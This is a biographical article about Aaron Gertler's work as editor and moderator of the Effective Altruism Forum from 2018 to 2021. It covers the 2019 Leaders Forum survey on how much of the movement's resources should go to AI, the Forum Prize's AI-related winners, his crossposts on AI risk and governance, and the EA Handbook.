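# Aaron Gertler's work as an editor and writer on AI risk in effective altruism

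## Gertler's route to the EA Forum and the place of AI risk there, 2014–2020

Aaron Gertler is a writer and editor who ran the Effective Altruism Forum for three years, until December 2021. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. Gertler later worked in communications at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and now writes for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice for social impact. He is not an AI researcher. He has contributed to the debate over AI risk (the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction) mostly as an editor, by choosing, reposting, rewarding and explaining other people's writing.

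### Causes in competition

People in effective altruism argue about which problems, or "causes", to prioritize because money and working time spent on one cannot go to another. Much of the argument has been about global health, farm animal welfare, and threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Supporters of AI safety, the technical and policy work meant to reduce AI risk, have often reasoned from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, so on this view even a small reduction in its probability could outweigh a large and certain benefit to people alive now. Others find that too speculative a reason to move money away from malaria nets. But anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few decades can also worry about them for the sake of people alive today, without relying on longtermism.

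80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated that the movement spent about $416 million in 2019, with 44% going to global health, 13% to farm animals and 10% to AI. By contrast, among the most engaged respondents to a 2019 survey of the movement, AI accounted for 18% of the causes they said they worked on and global poverty for 6%. 80,000 Hours called its estimates extremely rough, but thought them good enough to reject the charge that AI dominated effective altruism.

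Even so, opinion was moving towards the long term. The *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that global poverty was still the most popular single cause, but when respondents had to pick one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future and catastrophic risk, more than chose any other. About 42% had changed their main cause since joining, and most of those had left global poverty. The series' introduction cites a recent warning by the philosopher Peter Singer that making existential risk the movement's public face would threaten its breadth.

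### From Yale to CEA

Gertler first took part in effective altruism as a student, when he started an EA group at Yale in 2014. He wrote in *Writing about my job* (2021) that he ran it "just well enough that it didn't collapse". It began with about ten members and ended with about eight. According to his Centre for Effective Altruism staff page, *Aaron Gertler*, he studied cognitive science and wrote a thesis on how charities can communicate better with donors. He also did a lot of student journalism, and he credits his later career more to that writing practice than to his organising.

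After Yale, Gertler spent 16 months in technical support at the software company Epic. He applied to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, reached the last round and was rejected. He then spent another 16 months tutoring, copywriting and consulting, and did not think to apply for another job in effective altruism ("That was dumb and I regret it"). When he applied to Open Philanthropy, he was again rejected in the last round, but its staff referred him to a CEA event for people interested in operations work.

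That led to some short operations jobs. In one, he handled logistics for a workshop held by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. It is the only job before CEA that he describes as having a tie to AI safety. He then applied to roughly ten employers, spending about 130 hours on applications, interviews and trials, and CEA hired him as a content specialist.

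Gertler's own pages differ slightly on the dates. His current Forum biography gives 2016–18 for the operations work and 2019–2021 for CEA, but he was already drafting posts for CEA on a trial basis in September 2018, and he signed the Forum's relaunch post that November. The relaunch was therefore part of his work for CEA.

### Running the new Forum

CEA took over the original Forum in 2017 at the request of Ryan Carey, who had set it up. The old software was due to reach the end of its life the following year, so CEA decided to move to the code behind LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, as it explained in *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* (2018). Gertler opened the new site on 8 November 2018 with *Welcome to the New Forum!*, which expressed the hope that it would become "the online hub for figuring out how to do good".

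Readers' votes largely determine how visible a post is on the EA Forum. Under the rules in *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* (2018), each post and each user has a score called karma, and a post becomes more visible as its score rises. Readers can hold down the vote button to cast a "strong" vote, and votes carry more weight as the voter's own karma grows. Gertler's position gave him no direct control over these scores, so whether a post on AI did well depended largely on the voters, especially established users.

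The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* (2018) lists CEA's four moderators as of September 2018, and Gertler was not yet one of them. He later became what *How to use the Forum* calls "lead moderator". In a guide posted the day before the relaunch, he explained the moderation rules, which were light. Moderators would remove spam and offensive posts, but would rarely delete comments and would spend more of their effort encouraging good contributors. They would also decide whether a post started on the Frontpage, for ideas of lasting interest, or in a Community section, for news and discussion about the movement itself.

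AI safety was an early test of that division. Gertler had first described Frontpage posts as useful even to readers who knew only the basic concepts of effective altruism. Under that wording, a technical AI post would have had no obvious place on the site's main page. A reader asked about a post on AI safety written for people who already understood machine learning, and argued that intellectual progress often builds on fairly advanced ideas. Another moderator agreed that such a post belonged on the Frontpage, and Gertler changed the definition slightly.

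Sorting by hand also caused delays. One writer, who had timed a 2018 AI review for the end-of-year giving season, later complained that it took four days and several emails to get the post onto the Frontpage. By then about a third of the remaining season had passed. The writer blamed the procedure, which delayed other posts in the same way, and did not accuse anyone of disfavouring AI.

In the guide, Gertler also asked critics for "supportive skepticism", which meant supporting the strongest parts of an idea, helping to fix its weaknesses, and giving feedback kindly. Users had told CEA that posting felt intimidating because a new post could draw plenty of criticism and few suggestions. He encouraged people to post summaries, unfinished research and links to good material from other sites, which would become a large part of his own output.

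Gertler's earlier piece, *Share Impressions Before Credences* (2018), was about how people should argue once they are talking. It distinguished an "impression", the view a person reaches alone, from a "credence", the view that person holds after hearing other people. Gertler wrote it as a trial piece for the CEA job. His example was two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max. Aaron says the chance of rain is 60%. Max had thought 80%, so he averages the two numbers to get 70%. If Max then reports 70%, Aaron averages it with his own 60% and ends at 65%, in effect counting his own opinion twice. If Max reports his original 80% instead, both end at 70%.

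The advice applies to any group whose members defer to one another. One commenter agreed with the principle but rarely saw anyone follow it. Gertler had noticed the same thing and suggested a stock phrase that would let people pause and state where they had started. The post received only 9 karma, and neither it nor its comments applied the idea to AI.

In July 2019 Gertler made a more practical offer, which was much better received. In *Editing available for EA Forum drafts*, he told users that he would read any post before publication, free of charge, as part of his job. He did this until he left CEA, and called it "a widely-demanded service". The announcement earned 118 karma, according to the list of posts on his profile, *Aaron Gertler*. He roughly estimated that by 2021 he spent about a quarter of his working time writing and editing for other people, including Forum authors, and another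 quarter on things he sent out himself, such as the movement's newsletter and write-ups of the Forum's prizes. It is unknown how many of the drafts were about AI, so the offer is evidence of his reach as an editor but not of a preference for any cause.

In August 2020, with a US presidential election approaching, Gertler set out rules for political posts in *Politics on the EA Forum*. He did not ban any, but he kept two kinds off the homepage: posts for or against particular candidates, and posts on policy questions with only a "tenuous connection" to the main EA causes. Posts on policy directly connected to a core cause could still go on the Frontpage, and his example was a campaign to raise Canadian development aid. By the same reasoning, a post on AI regulation would qualify, though he did not mention AI.

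A later reader objected that no official list of main causes existed, and that the rule could hide effective political work simply because it was political. The objection has some merit, since a policy that gives more room to core causes favours whatever already counts as one, as AI risk did by 2020. The rule lasted well beyond Gertler's time. When users disputed it again in November 2024, in the thread *Politics and the EA Forum*, the Forum's JP Addison answered by quoting the 2020 wording.

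### The 2019 Leaders Forum survey

The most direct evidence from these years on how much weight AI should get came from a survey that Gertler wrote up but did not take. CEA held a yearly invitation-only event, the EA Leaders Forum, for executives, researchers and other experienced staff. Around the start of July 2019, CEA sent 56 invitees a questionnaire compiled with 80,000 Hours, and 33 replied. Six of them worked at Open Philanthropy, four at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and three each at CEA and 80,000 Hours. MIRI, the AI company DeepMind, Animal Charity Evaluators and the Good Food Institute had one each. Gertler helped with operations at the event and published the results that November.

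CEA asked roughly what percentage of the movement's resources should go to each area over the next five years. "Resources" meant some fraction of Open Philanthropy's money, possible gifts from other large donors, and the skills and influence of the thousand or so most engaged people. Gertler grouped the average answers into long-term causes (54.3%), near-term causes (23.5%), and "meta" work, which meant building the movement and researching its priorities (20.3%). The remainder went to causes respondents had added themselves.

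The questionnaire had separate rows for shorter AI timelines, in which very capable systems arrive soon, and longer ones. One commenter read the shorter-timeline share as 18%, and another put AI as a whole at around 30%. By the second estimate, AI made up more than half of the long-term share and exceeded global health and all animal welfare combined.

Yet some of the same respondents were uneasy about the movement's focus on AI. Asked what the movement might regret in five years, one named overfunding AI or focusing on it too closely. Another feared "too big a bet on AI" and thought AI would probably fall short of expectations. A third wanted longtermists to have more to do besides AI and biosecurity. When asked which skills the movement would need, respondents also named technical AI expertise (about 7% of answers) less often than government and policy expertise or management (roughly 12–13%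 each).

Gertler had warned near the top of his write-up that the results were a snapshot of a small group, not a consensus of the movement. Some readers thought the warning far too weak. One pointed out that the organisations on the list leaned towards longtermism and existential risk, especially AI, and estimated that about half of the respondents were based in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. GiveWell and several groups that recruit for global health or animal causes were absent. This reader argued that a 30% share for AI would mean something radically different if people who favour other causes had been left out than if it came from a cross-section of leaders. Another commenter doubted that averaging the answers made sense, since respondents would want more for the causes they worked on.

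Gertler "mostly" agreed with the critic about the averages, said that he "wouldn't put much stock in the cause-area data", and added that most participants had probably answered very quickly. He also acknowledged that the event "did skew longtermist". He still saw some use in the numbers as a check for extreme results, since a median of zero for wild animal welfare, for example, would have been worth knowing about. He conceded less about the guest list, saying that three of the seven organisations the critic had named did have people among the invitees, but that those people had not attended or had not filled in the form.

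His executive director, Max Dalton, conceded more, writing that CEA had a history of pushing longtermism "in somewhat underhand ways" and citing an introductory handbook he had published that probably over-represented AI safety. Dalton, who was responsible for the event, also gave the thread's fairest description of the sample when he said the respondents were some people whom CEA staff had found it useful to bring together. He thought the write-up encouraged readers to hear "EA leaders think X" instead.

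Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours later checked whether the poor sample had still given a roughly correct answer by comparing the leaders' ideal split with the 2019 EA Survey, in which about 2,100 people had rated their own engagement from 1 to 5. Gertler posted the analysis on the Forum for him. Of the roughly 450 people who rated themselves 5, 48% named a longtermist cause as the most important, 28% a meta cause and 24% a near-term one. Including those who rated themselves 4 lowered the longtermist share to 43% and raised the near-term share to 33%. Forum users gave similar answers to the leaders'. Among people who rated themselves 3, global poverty and climate change were the top causes. Todd concluded that the leaders' views matched those of the more engaged half of the movement fairly well, and that the main gap was between that half and the newcomers.

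The comparison is loose, as Todd said, because one group divided a budget and the other picked a top cause. Some readers raised a more serious objection by asking how the engaged half had come to think alike. People who did not care for longtermism might have drifted away, or stopped describing themselves as engaged, while giving and working just as before. Todd agreed that this might be a factor, but said the problem would then be that people were leaving over the core's unusual causes, not that leaders were failing to represent the core. One commenter knew many more people who had converted to longtermism than had left over it, but was not sure this held across the movement. Survey data going back to 2017 showed many respondents switching to long-term causes, especially AI, but surveys of current members exclude people who have already left.

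Later figures allow a comparison on AI alone. 80,000 Hours described the results of a 2020 survey at a successor event, where a larger share of attendees worked for longtermist organisations, as very similar to those of 2019. In *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (2024), Elsey and Moss asked ordinary members of the movement a budget question. About 600 members took part in the survey.

| Whose figure | Share for AI |
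|---|---|
| Estimated actual funding, 2019 (80,000 Hours) | 10% |
| Estimated actual funding and labour, 2019 (80,000 Hours) | 13% |
| Leaders Forum ideal, 2019 (a commenter's reading) | about 30% |
| Successor event's ideal, 2020 (80,000 Hours) | 28% |
| Members' ideal, winter 2023–24 (Elsey and Moss) | 23.2% |

The members wanted a smaller share for AI than the leaders had wanted, and a larger share for global health, which was the members' largest item at 29.7%. Their ideal share for AI was still about twice what it actually received in 2019. The two groups' ideals were recorded four years apart, and Elsey and Moss found that ratings of AI risk rose steadily between 2019 and 2022, so the gap between leaders and members in 2019 may well have been wider than the table shows.

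One reader of these later results thought the causation was reversed, with the leaders showing little interest in global health partly because CEA had not been inviting the people who promoted it. Moss agreed that engagement differs from commitment, but noted that other measures of involvement also show the tilt towards longtermism, even among people who have pledged to give part of their income to charity. So the guest list probably inflated the leaders' figure for AI, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

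## The Forum Prize and the email digest, 2018–2021

CEA launched the Forum Prize in November 2018, the month the new site opened, and awarded it until 2021 to the posts its judges thought best. Gertler announced the winners, beginning with *EA Forum Prize* (2018). By May 2019 he was adding comments on each winning post, which he labelled as his own views, not the judges'. CEA wanted well-organised research that informed readers rather than just persuading them. It hoped the prize money would encourage such posts, but cared more about giving other users good examples to follow.

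### How the judges chose

In the first round, any post from that month could win unless CEA staff had written it. CEA excluded the judges' own posts in December but allowed them again from May 2019, reasoning that volunteers should not lose their chance of a prize. It also ruled out procedural posts from CEA and its grant-making arm EA Funds, posts that only linked to something else, and posts whose karma had not risen since publication. Later rules excluded links to other people's work with "little or no additional commentary". By January 2021, a post also needed at least five votes besides its author's.

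Seven people judged the first round: the four moderators and the three users with the most karma when the new site opened. Gertler was not among them, but he was voting by June 2019. When the moderator Julia Wise stepped down that spring, he listed six users who might replace her, and two of them, Larks and Khorton, agreed to join. One reader, who had posted about as often as they had, asked how he had picked them. Gertler answered that both had criticised CEA's work fairly, which would help offset any "pro-CEA slant" on the panel. Larks also knew the AI safety literature well and had won first prize in December 2018 for a review of it.

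Judges could not vote for their own posts or their colleagues', but otherwise used their own criteria. For the first eight rounds they used approval voting, in which each judge marks every post they think deserves to win and the posts with the most marks win. Ties were settled by a runoff, as in the first round, when three posts tied for third place.

CEA replaced this system in July 2019. Each judge now had ten votes a month to divide among the posts, with a maximum of three per post, so using all ten meant supporting at least four posts. From August, CEA also let judges carry over unused votes, giving each judge extra votes equal to ten minus the number they had cast the month before. In the published example, a judge who cast 7 votes one month had 13 the next. The formula counted only the previous month, so a judge who sat out two months in a row would return with 20 votes, not 30. Read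 literally, it would also have taken three votes from a judge who had just used 13, which CEA almost certainly didn't intend. The monthly announcements show that CEA adopted the ten votes after dropping the runoffs, though a later summary on the EA Forum describes both as parts of one system.

Prizes for comments also began in July 2019. Gertler chose these winners, though the other judges could veto his choices and, in many later rounds, suggest their own. In the first month he read every comment on every post. He ignored karma unless users had heavily downvoted a comment. Each award was $50 at first, then $75, and $125 in the final round.

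### The AI-related winners

CEA named 117 winning entries over 31 rounds, with three winners in 19 rounds and five in the other 12. Ten of the 117 (8.5%) were mainly about AI, its risks or its governance. That count includes a question-and-answer thread with an AI forecaster that also covered other subjects, but excludes posts about extinction risk in general.

| Round | Place | Author and subject | Money |
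|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 1st | Larks, review of AI alignment research and charities | $999 |
| May 2019 | 3rd | Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, recommender systems | $250 |
| October 2019 | 2nd | Richard Ngo, AI safety research outside the field of AI | $500 |
| February 2020 | 1st | Buck Shlegeris, his case for working on AI safety | $750 |
| July 2020 | 4th | Gavin Leech, academia's contribution to AI safety | $200 |
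| September 2020 | 3rd | Allan Dafoe, AI governance | $200 |
| November 2020 | 2nd | Anthony Aguirre, autonomous weapons | $300 |
| January 2021 | 2nd | Ajeya Cotra, questions and answers | $0 |
| January 2021 | 4th | Toph, expertise in AI hardware | $300 |
| April 2021 | 4th | Joe Carlsmith, risk from power-seeking AI | $0 |

Three other first-place posts are borderline: one on information security careers (June 2019), one on whether economic history points towards a "singularity" of explosive growth (September 2020), and one by Holden Karnofsky on humanity's future (the final round). Including them would raise the share to 11%. The ten clear cases won $3,499, about 7% of the roughly $50,000 that CEA awarded for posts.

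By either count, AI's share of the winners was close to its estimated 10% share of the movement's spending in 2019, and far below the roughly 30% that the Leaders Forum respondents wanted. Determining whether the judges favoured or neglected the subject would require a count of the eligible posts on AI.

Carlsmith's report gave the most direct argument for AI risk. He thought there was a "small but substantive chance" that many people alive today would see AI systems permanently take power away from humanity. He made a first attempt to quantify the risk, but said his main aim was to set out the arguments clearly enough for others to debate them. In his comments on the April winners in *EA Forum Prize* (2021), Gertler focused on how Carlsmith handled the discussion below the post. Carlsmith restated his critics' views in his own words before answering, and made clear how tentative some of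 his numbers were.

Leech questioned a common reason for putting more people into AI safety, that hardly anyone works on it. He argued that academia is enormous and that some of its research is relevant even if nobody labels it AI safety, so academics in neighbouring fields might contribute as much as the small community of dedicated researchers. If he was right, the field was less neglected than it looked, which weakens the case for moving people into it from other causes. When CEA announced the July 2020 winners, Gertler wrote that he did not know how he felt about Leech's conclusions, but he praised the post for laying out both sides.

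Dafoe wrote about how people and institutions make decisions about AI, and which arrangements would help them decide well. He expected AI to be among the most important developments of the coming decades. Gertler (2020), in *EA Forum Prize*, admitted that he had lacked a good definition of "AI governance" until he read the post. He particularly liked Dafoe's discussion of how research might help, since answering specific questions and giving decision-makers a general framework could require different kinds of research.

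Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, wrote a post about autonomous weapons for people in effective altruism who doubted that these weapons mattered much. He argued that an international agreement to avoid an arms race in them would set a precedent for governing more general AI, and that the necessary institutions were unlikely to develop quickly from scratch. Gertler wrote in CEA's announcement that he had been one of these sceptics, and that the post had made him think about the issue very differently "even if it didn't fully persuade me".

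He was similarly noncommittal about Vendrov and Nixon's proposal to work on the systems that choose what people see on YouTube and in news feeds. They argued that these systems already shape hours of daily life for hundreds of millions of people and raise some of the same problems as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Gertler was not sure the idea would become a major cause, but he liked that they listed their main uncertainties. In CEA's *EA Forum Prize winners for February 2020*, he also praised Shlegeris for naming his "cruxes", the points that would change his mind if they proved false.

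The comments Gertler chose are better evidence of his own taste, because he did not have to count anyone else's votes. In February 2020 he rewarded a summary of reasons to worry about AI risk. A year later he rewarded Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for comparing the regulation of AI with that of animal welfare. His choices for April 2021 included a comment on AI regulation in the EU and one by Ngo on why AI might be harder to build than people think. He evidently thought AI worth discussing, but these choices do not show how large he thought the risk was.

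### January 2021

AI did best in January 2021, when two of the five winning posts were about it. CEA gave first place and $500 to a critique of Giving Green, an organisation that recommends climate charities. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, came second with a post on AI, but a conflict-of-interest rule barred her from receiving the money because her employer was a major funder of CEA. CEA divided her $300 equally among the three lower-placed winners, raising each of their prizes from $200 to $300. Toph's post on AI hardware came fourth. The other two were an analysis by Yale's EA group, which found that its scores for fellowship applicants did not predict who would stay involved, and a question about whether "cause areas" are a sensible way to divide up problems.

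Gertler picked out answers in Cotra's thread that addressed why people disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, why someone might expect it sooner than she did, and what was holding back AI forecasting. He noticed that when people disagreed with her, she asked how their models, definitions or values differed from hers instead of assuming they were wrong.

Toph, who was trying to plan a career, had seen AI hardware mentioned in an 80,000 Hours article. He spent about 100 hours looking into it, then invited readers to criticise his plans. Gertler liked that Toph had looked for people who had followed the career paths he described, and suggested that other users write up another topic from the same article. He also gave one of that month's five comment prizes to Asya Bergal for a comment on forecasting AI hardware.

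### What could not win

The same conflict-of-interest policy denied prize money to Carlsmith and Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, but they still received the recognition. The rule on link-posts could exclude good work altogether. CEA said it valued link-posts but wanted the Prize to reward original writing or useful commentary. An AI paper on a laboratory's website, or a good post on LessWrong, was therefore unlikely to win unless someone wrote about it at some length on the Forum. This is an inference from the rules, and CEA did not mention AI when it explained them.

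Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy but posted it on the Forum himself. Gertler thanked him for posting it, because many long documents by research organisations never appeared there. The judges chose the winners from the AI writing that people posted to the Forum, so the winners are a poor guide to what the judges thought of AI research as a whole.

Some readers thought the Prize favoured professional researchers even among Forum posts. They said so in comments on CEA's *EA Forum Prize winners for June 2019*, which listed three winning posts, all written by employees of EA organisations. One reader saw little hope for "casual" writers competing with people paid to do research. Another thought the first-place post, on information security and by two Open Philanthropy staff, read like an announcement and was a "relatively bad first place". A judge replied that he valued posts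 about careers few people had considered, and the critic partly backed down. Gertler said this was the first month in eight in which employees of EA organisations had written all the winning posts. He set a higher bar for posts by such employees, but had voted for all three winners.

### Review and end

In *How should we run the EA Forum Prize?* (June 2020), Gertler asked users what to do with the Prize's budget of roughly $20,000 a year. Some had told him they found the Prize valuable or motivating, but not as many as he had hoped. CEA had committed to continuing it only through that month's round. The options he listed included more but smaller prizes, prizes on set themes, a judge for each major cause, separate awards for professionals and amateurs, and no prize at all.

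Past winners disagreed about whether the Prize had motivated them. Max Carpendale, who won in April 2019, called both the money and the reputation extremely valuable. Ngo found the Prize "disproportionately motivating", and suspected that it made him want to write more for the Forum than he would endorse on reflection. Marisa Jurczyk said the money had not led to any extra posts, and thought karma was a better social reward. Michael St. Jules doubted that the difference between $200 and $500 would add much motivation beyond the karma and recognition, and favoured a larger number of smaller awards. Another past winner called the Prize "distracting and unnecessarily divisive" in a survey.

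Pablo Stafforini suggested restricting the prizes to existing users whose names began with the letters A to L, and seeing whether their posts improved compared with everyone else's. CEA could have learned more from this experiment than from these reports, but evidently did not try it, since later winners came from both halves of the alphabet.

Will Bradshaw, who supported the Prize, opposed having a judge for each cause. He could recall winners on global health, animal welfare, the long-term future and the movement itself, and feared that judges representing causes would encourage factions.

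Ryan Carey, who had founded the original Forum, argued that CEA's Prize would do more good if it were open to work on any site, because almost everything useful to the movement appeared outside the Forum. Gertler compared the Prize to a literary journal, which he thought would probably encourage more good writing by paying people who submitted stories than by giving money to authors who had never heard of it. He asked Carey for examples and said he would like to crosspost such pieces. Carey's list included a LessWrong post asking whether there was an AI "overhang". If Gertler had simply reposted it, more Forum users would have seen it, but his rules would have made it ineligible for the Prize.

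CEA kept the Prize but split it among more people. From the June 2020 round onward, one winner received $500, another $300 and three others $200 each. Gertler fell behind on the announcements, and users did not learn the April 2021 results until 29 July.

He ended the Prize that October with *EA Forum Prize* (2021), which covered May to July. He wrote that its impact had been hard to measure and that the best evidence suggested it was not "a strong incentive for most authors". CEA planned to spend the money on other contests and perhaps on prizes for first-time authors.

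Several readers answered that they would miss the Prize as a reading list. One said it had barely improved her own posts but had definitely led her to read more good ones. Zach Stein-Perlman thought CEA had focused too much on producing good posts and too little on helping people find them. They had a point, since CEA had said from the beginning that showing people good work mattered more than the incentive to produce it.

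### The digest and the newsletter

CEA also sent reading recommendations by email. On 14 September 2020, Gertler invited users to sign up for the Forum's digest. He also worked on the EA Newsletter, which CEA sent to the wider movement. Stein-Perlman thought the newsletter was not selective enough to replace the Prize.

Sarah Cheng ran the Forum and CEA's Online Team before leaving for 80,000 Hours. She then wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that the newsletter had passed 60,000 subscribers in mid-2025. It therefore had fewer than that throughout Gertler's time. She also thought the "laissez-faire community management of 2021", Gertler's last year, no longer suited the site.

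## Crossposts, introductory reading and a fiction contest, 2020–2021

Gertler posted a great deal of other people's work on the Forum, although CEA did not give prizes for bare links to such work. Forum users call a text that first appeared elsewhere a "crosspost".

Gertler gave his clearest reason for doing this in July 2020, when he and Ryan Carey were discussing the future of the Prize. Carey wanted the Prize to cover work on any site, because he doubted that most people able to write useful things would write them for the Forum. In the comments on Gertler's question, a user named Edo Arad said that asking where useful writing appeared was a distraction, since the Forum was probably the best place for writing aimed at the movement. Carey replied that Arad had it backwards, because the Forum existed only to promote useful ideas and the people running it needed to know where those ideas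 were.

Gertler took Carey's complaint as "a good argument for more crossposting". He would rather put a good blog post on the Forum than hope readers would follow many new blogs because a Prize announcement had mentioned them. He also considered adding a box where users could suggest links. Carey agreed that crossposting was one way to gather material, but said Twitter and Reddit were better designed for it.

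Only one of Carey's five example blog posts, on an AI "overhang", was about AI. None of the five appears under Gertler's name on the Forum, so the exchange is better evidence of how he thought about crossposting than of any change in what he posted. He had been crossposting since at least 2019.

In August the two discussed paying bloggers directly. Gertler guessed that the Prize's budget might give a dozen of them a solid incentive. Carey thought a successful scheme would need more money, and first wanted to know why earlier prizes for AI alignment research had not worked. The following April, Gertler asked all users what older material belonged in the Forum's archives.

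### Krueger's list of heuristics

On 16 July 2020, two weeks before he answered Carey, Gertler reposted a list of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that the case for AI risk fails. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, had posted the list on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. Krueger wanted to explain why so many of his colleagues dismissed AI risk without looking into it. He argued that nobody can examine every alarming claim, and even a brief look takes time away from something else, so people use heuristics to decide which claims deserve a hearing. The case for AI risk fails many heuristics that usually work well, so at first glance its supporters can resemble people who think the earth is flat.

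Krueger wrote his eight heuristics in the voice of a sceptic who had barely encountered the subject. The sceptic says that only outsiders such as Elon Musk are worried, and that people have predicted disaster from every new technology while the world has kept getting better. Other objections are that the idea comes from science fiction, that nobody can test it, and that extreme predictions rarely come true. Another is that a researcher whose own systems are "dumb as doorknobs" has no experience that would make the danger plausible. The sceptic also complains that nobody can describe how the catastrophe would happen, and asks whether the best that believers can do is the "paperclip maximizer", a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

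Krueger wrote at the end that many of these reactions rested on serious misunderstandings, and that a number of experts thought the danger plausible and important. He was not trying to refute the case for AI risk. He thought researchers should not refuse to listen to a well-made case from someone they respect, but he was less sure that a researcher who had seen only a few headlines about Musk had a duty to look further.

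One commenter objected that the post *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) presented disputed claims as facts, in both its title and its list, and corrected this only in the last paragraph. A reader who skimmed the post could easily miss the correction. The commenter cited psychological research in which false information kept influencing people's reasoning even when they clearly remembered the retraction. Warning them in advance reduced the effect but did not remove it. The commenter suggested beginning each item with "Some people may believe" and moving the correction to the top.

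The same commenter thought that several of the heuristics were sound and should make people somewhat less worried about AI, but that the one about science fiction was wrong. The mathematician I. J. Good had already written in 1959 that an intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

On the EA Forum, a commenter who described themselves as a senior researcher in the field was harsher, objecting that Krueger had deliberately caricatured some of the heuristics and saying that posts like this put them off joining such discussions. A second commenter thought the list came close to mocking the sceptics, and suggested a fairer version by splitting "it's not empirically testable" into two claims. The first is that researchers do better work when they quickly learn whether an idea succeeded, which they can't do when working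 on a danger that may arrive only once. This concern had kept the second commenter out of the field for years, and they still considered it a major challenge. The second claim is that people should believe only what someone has already tested, which doesn't work for warnings that people must act on before they can find out whether they were true.

In his introductory note, Gertler said he was reposting the list because he thought it "worth building out further", and he directed readers to the comments on the original. He evidently also wrote the reply to the list's critics, in which he shared their annoyance at the word "good" in the title and agreed that Krueger could have kept the list simple with less caricature. But he argued that even the caricatures described what many people believed, and that short versions were easier to remember. This defence makes sense for an editor, because someone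 who has to explain AI risk to newcomers needs to know which objections they will bring, including the bad ones. The critics' complaint still holds for the sceptical researchers Krueger was describing, who would learn little from the list about why anyone disagreed with them.

### Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants

On 17 December 2020, Gertler posted Luke Muehlhauser's account of the AI governance grants made by Open Philanthropy, Gertler's future employer, and credited Muehlhauser in the first line.

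In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser was mainly interested in "transformative AI", software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He wrote that, in the worst case, even quite limited systems, well short of superintelligence, could have that much impact if the United States and Russia used them to automate key parts of nuclear command and accidentally started a large war.

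His example of what a funder might achieve also came from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force that studied what might happen to its weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year to help former Soviet states decommission their stockpiles. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

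Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, partly to learn how AI might develop and which policies would help. Open Philanthropy also paid for scholarships and supported career advice, hoping to bring capable people into the field. To improve the advice that governments received, it funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, and the Wilson Center, which ran seminars on AI for congressional staff. It also supported work on "assurance", or how to be confident that an advanced system will behave as it should.

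Much of this was research and training because Muehlhauser did not know which policies to push for. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase it by letting countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum by speeding up economic growth, but it would also leave less time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty," meaning that a funder might achieve what it wanted and still not know whether the result was good or bad.

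An example from Muehlhauser shows why this matters so much to a funder. A $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each, even though the chance of success is still 40%. Open Philanthropy often dropped goals for this reason.

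In the Forum version of Muehlhauser's *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, Gertler linked to the footnotes on Open Philanthropy's website "to save time on formatting". Readers had to click through to find the full list of grants and several of the frankest admissions. One was that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals, because its views were still changing too much. Another was that each of the projects Muehlhauser praised had presumably improved the odds only very slightly, and that he was usually not certain it had helped at all. The main text did discuss the central doubt, which was whether an intervention would do good or harm.

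### Other crossposts and a question about progress

Gertler's other crossposts on AI or closely related subjects also date from 2020. Gertler's profile gives these dates and scores:

| Date | Crosspost | Karma |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | AI Impacts on historic trends in technological progress | 55 |
| 2 April | "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a spoof of arguments against superhuman AI | 24 |
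| 16 June | "Modeling the Human Trajectory", Open Philanthropy's model of long-run economic growth | 50 |
| 15 September | A report on the computing power needed to match the human brain | 46 |
| 1 December | "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", on the moral claims that conscious machines might have | 12 |

Muehlhauser's account got 63 karma, the most of any of Gertler's AI crossposts. Krueger's list got only 25, while a post about the payments company Stripe buying carbon removal, which Gertler put up on the same day, got 65. His most popular crossposts during his time at CEA came in 2021 and were not about AI. They included a podcast with Sam Harris and the philosopher Will MacAskill (173 karma) and a post about building a career despite anxiety and depression (159). None of his crossposts that year had AI in its title, which suggests he was not trying very hard, if at all, to steer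 the Forum towards AI.

Gertler returned to the subject on 14 June 2021, when he asked users for an example of "recent, tangible progress in AI safety research". The question earned 35 karma. The second commenter on Krueger's list had raised a related problem, that people working to prevent a future disaster get little feedback on whether they are succeeding. Eight days later Gertler asked for examples of successful social change, and in August he asked what the whole movement's most notable accomplishments were, so he was not singling out AI safety for doubt. Someone who explains effective altruism to outsiders would want to be able to answer all three questions.

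### The EA Handbook

Gertler also had to decide what newcomers should read first. The 2018 edition of the *EA Handbook*, CEA's introductory collection, had drawn complaints for giving AI too much room, as Max Dalton later acknowledged. By then Gertler was working on a replacement. On 30 September 2019, six weeks before he published the Leaders Forum survey, he asked users what the third edition should include. It came out on 5 March 2020, and he asked for feedback on it in May.

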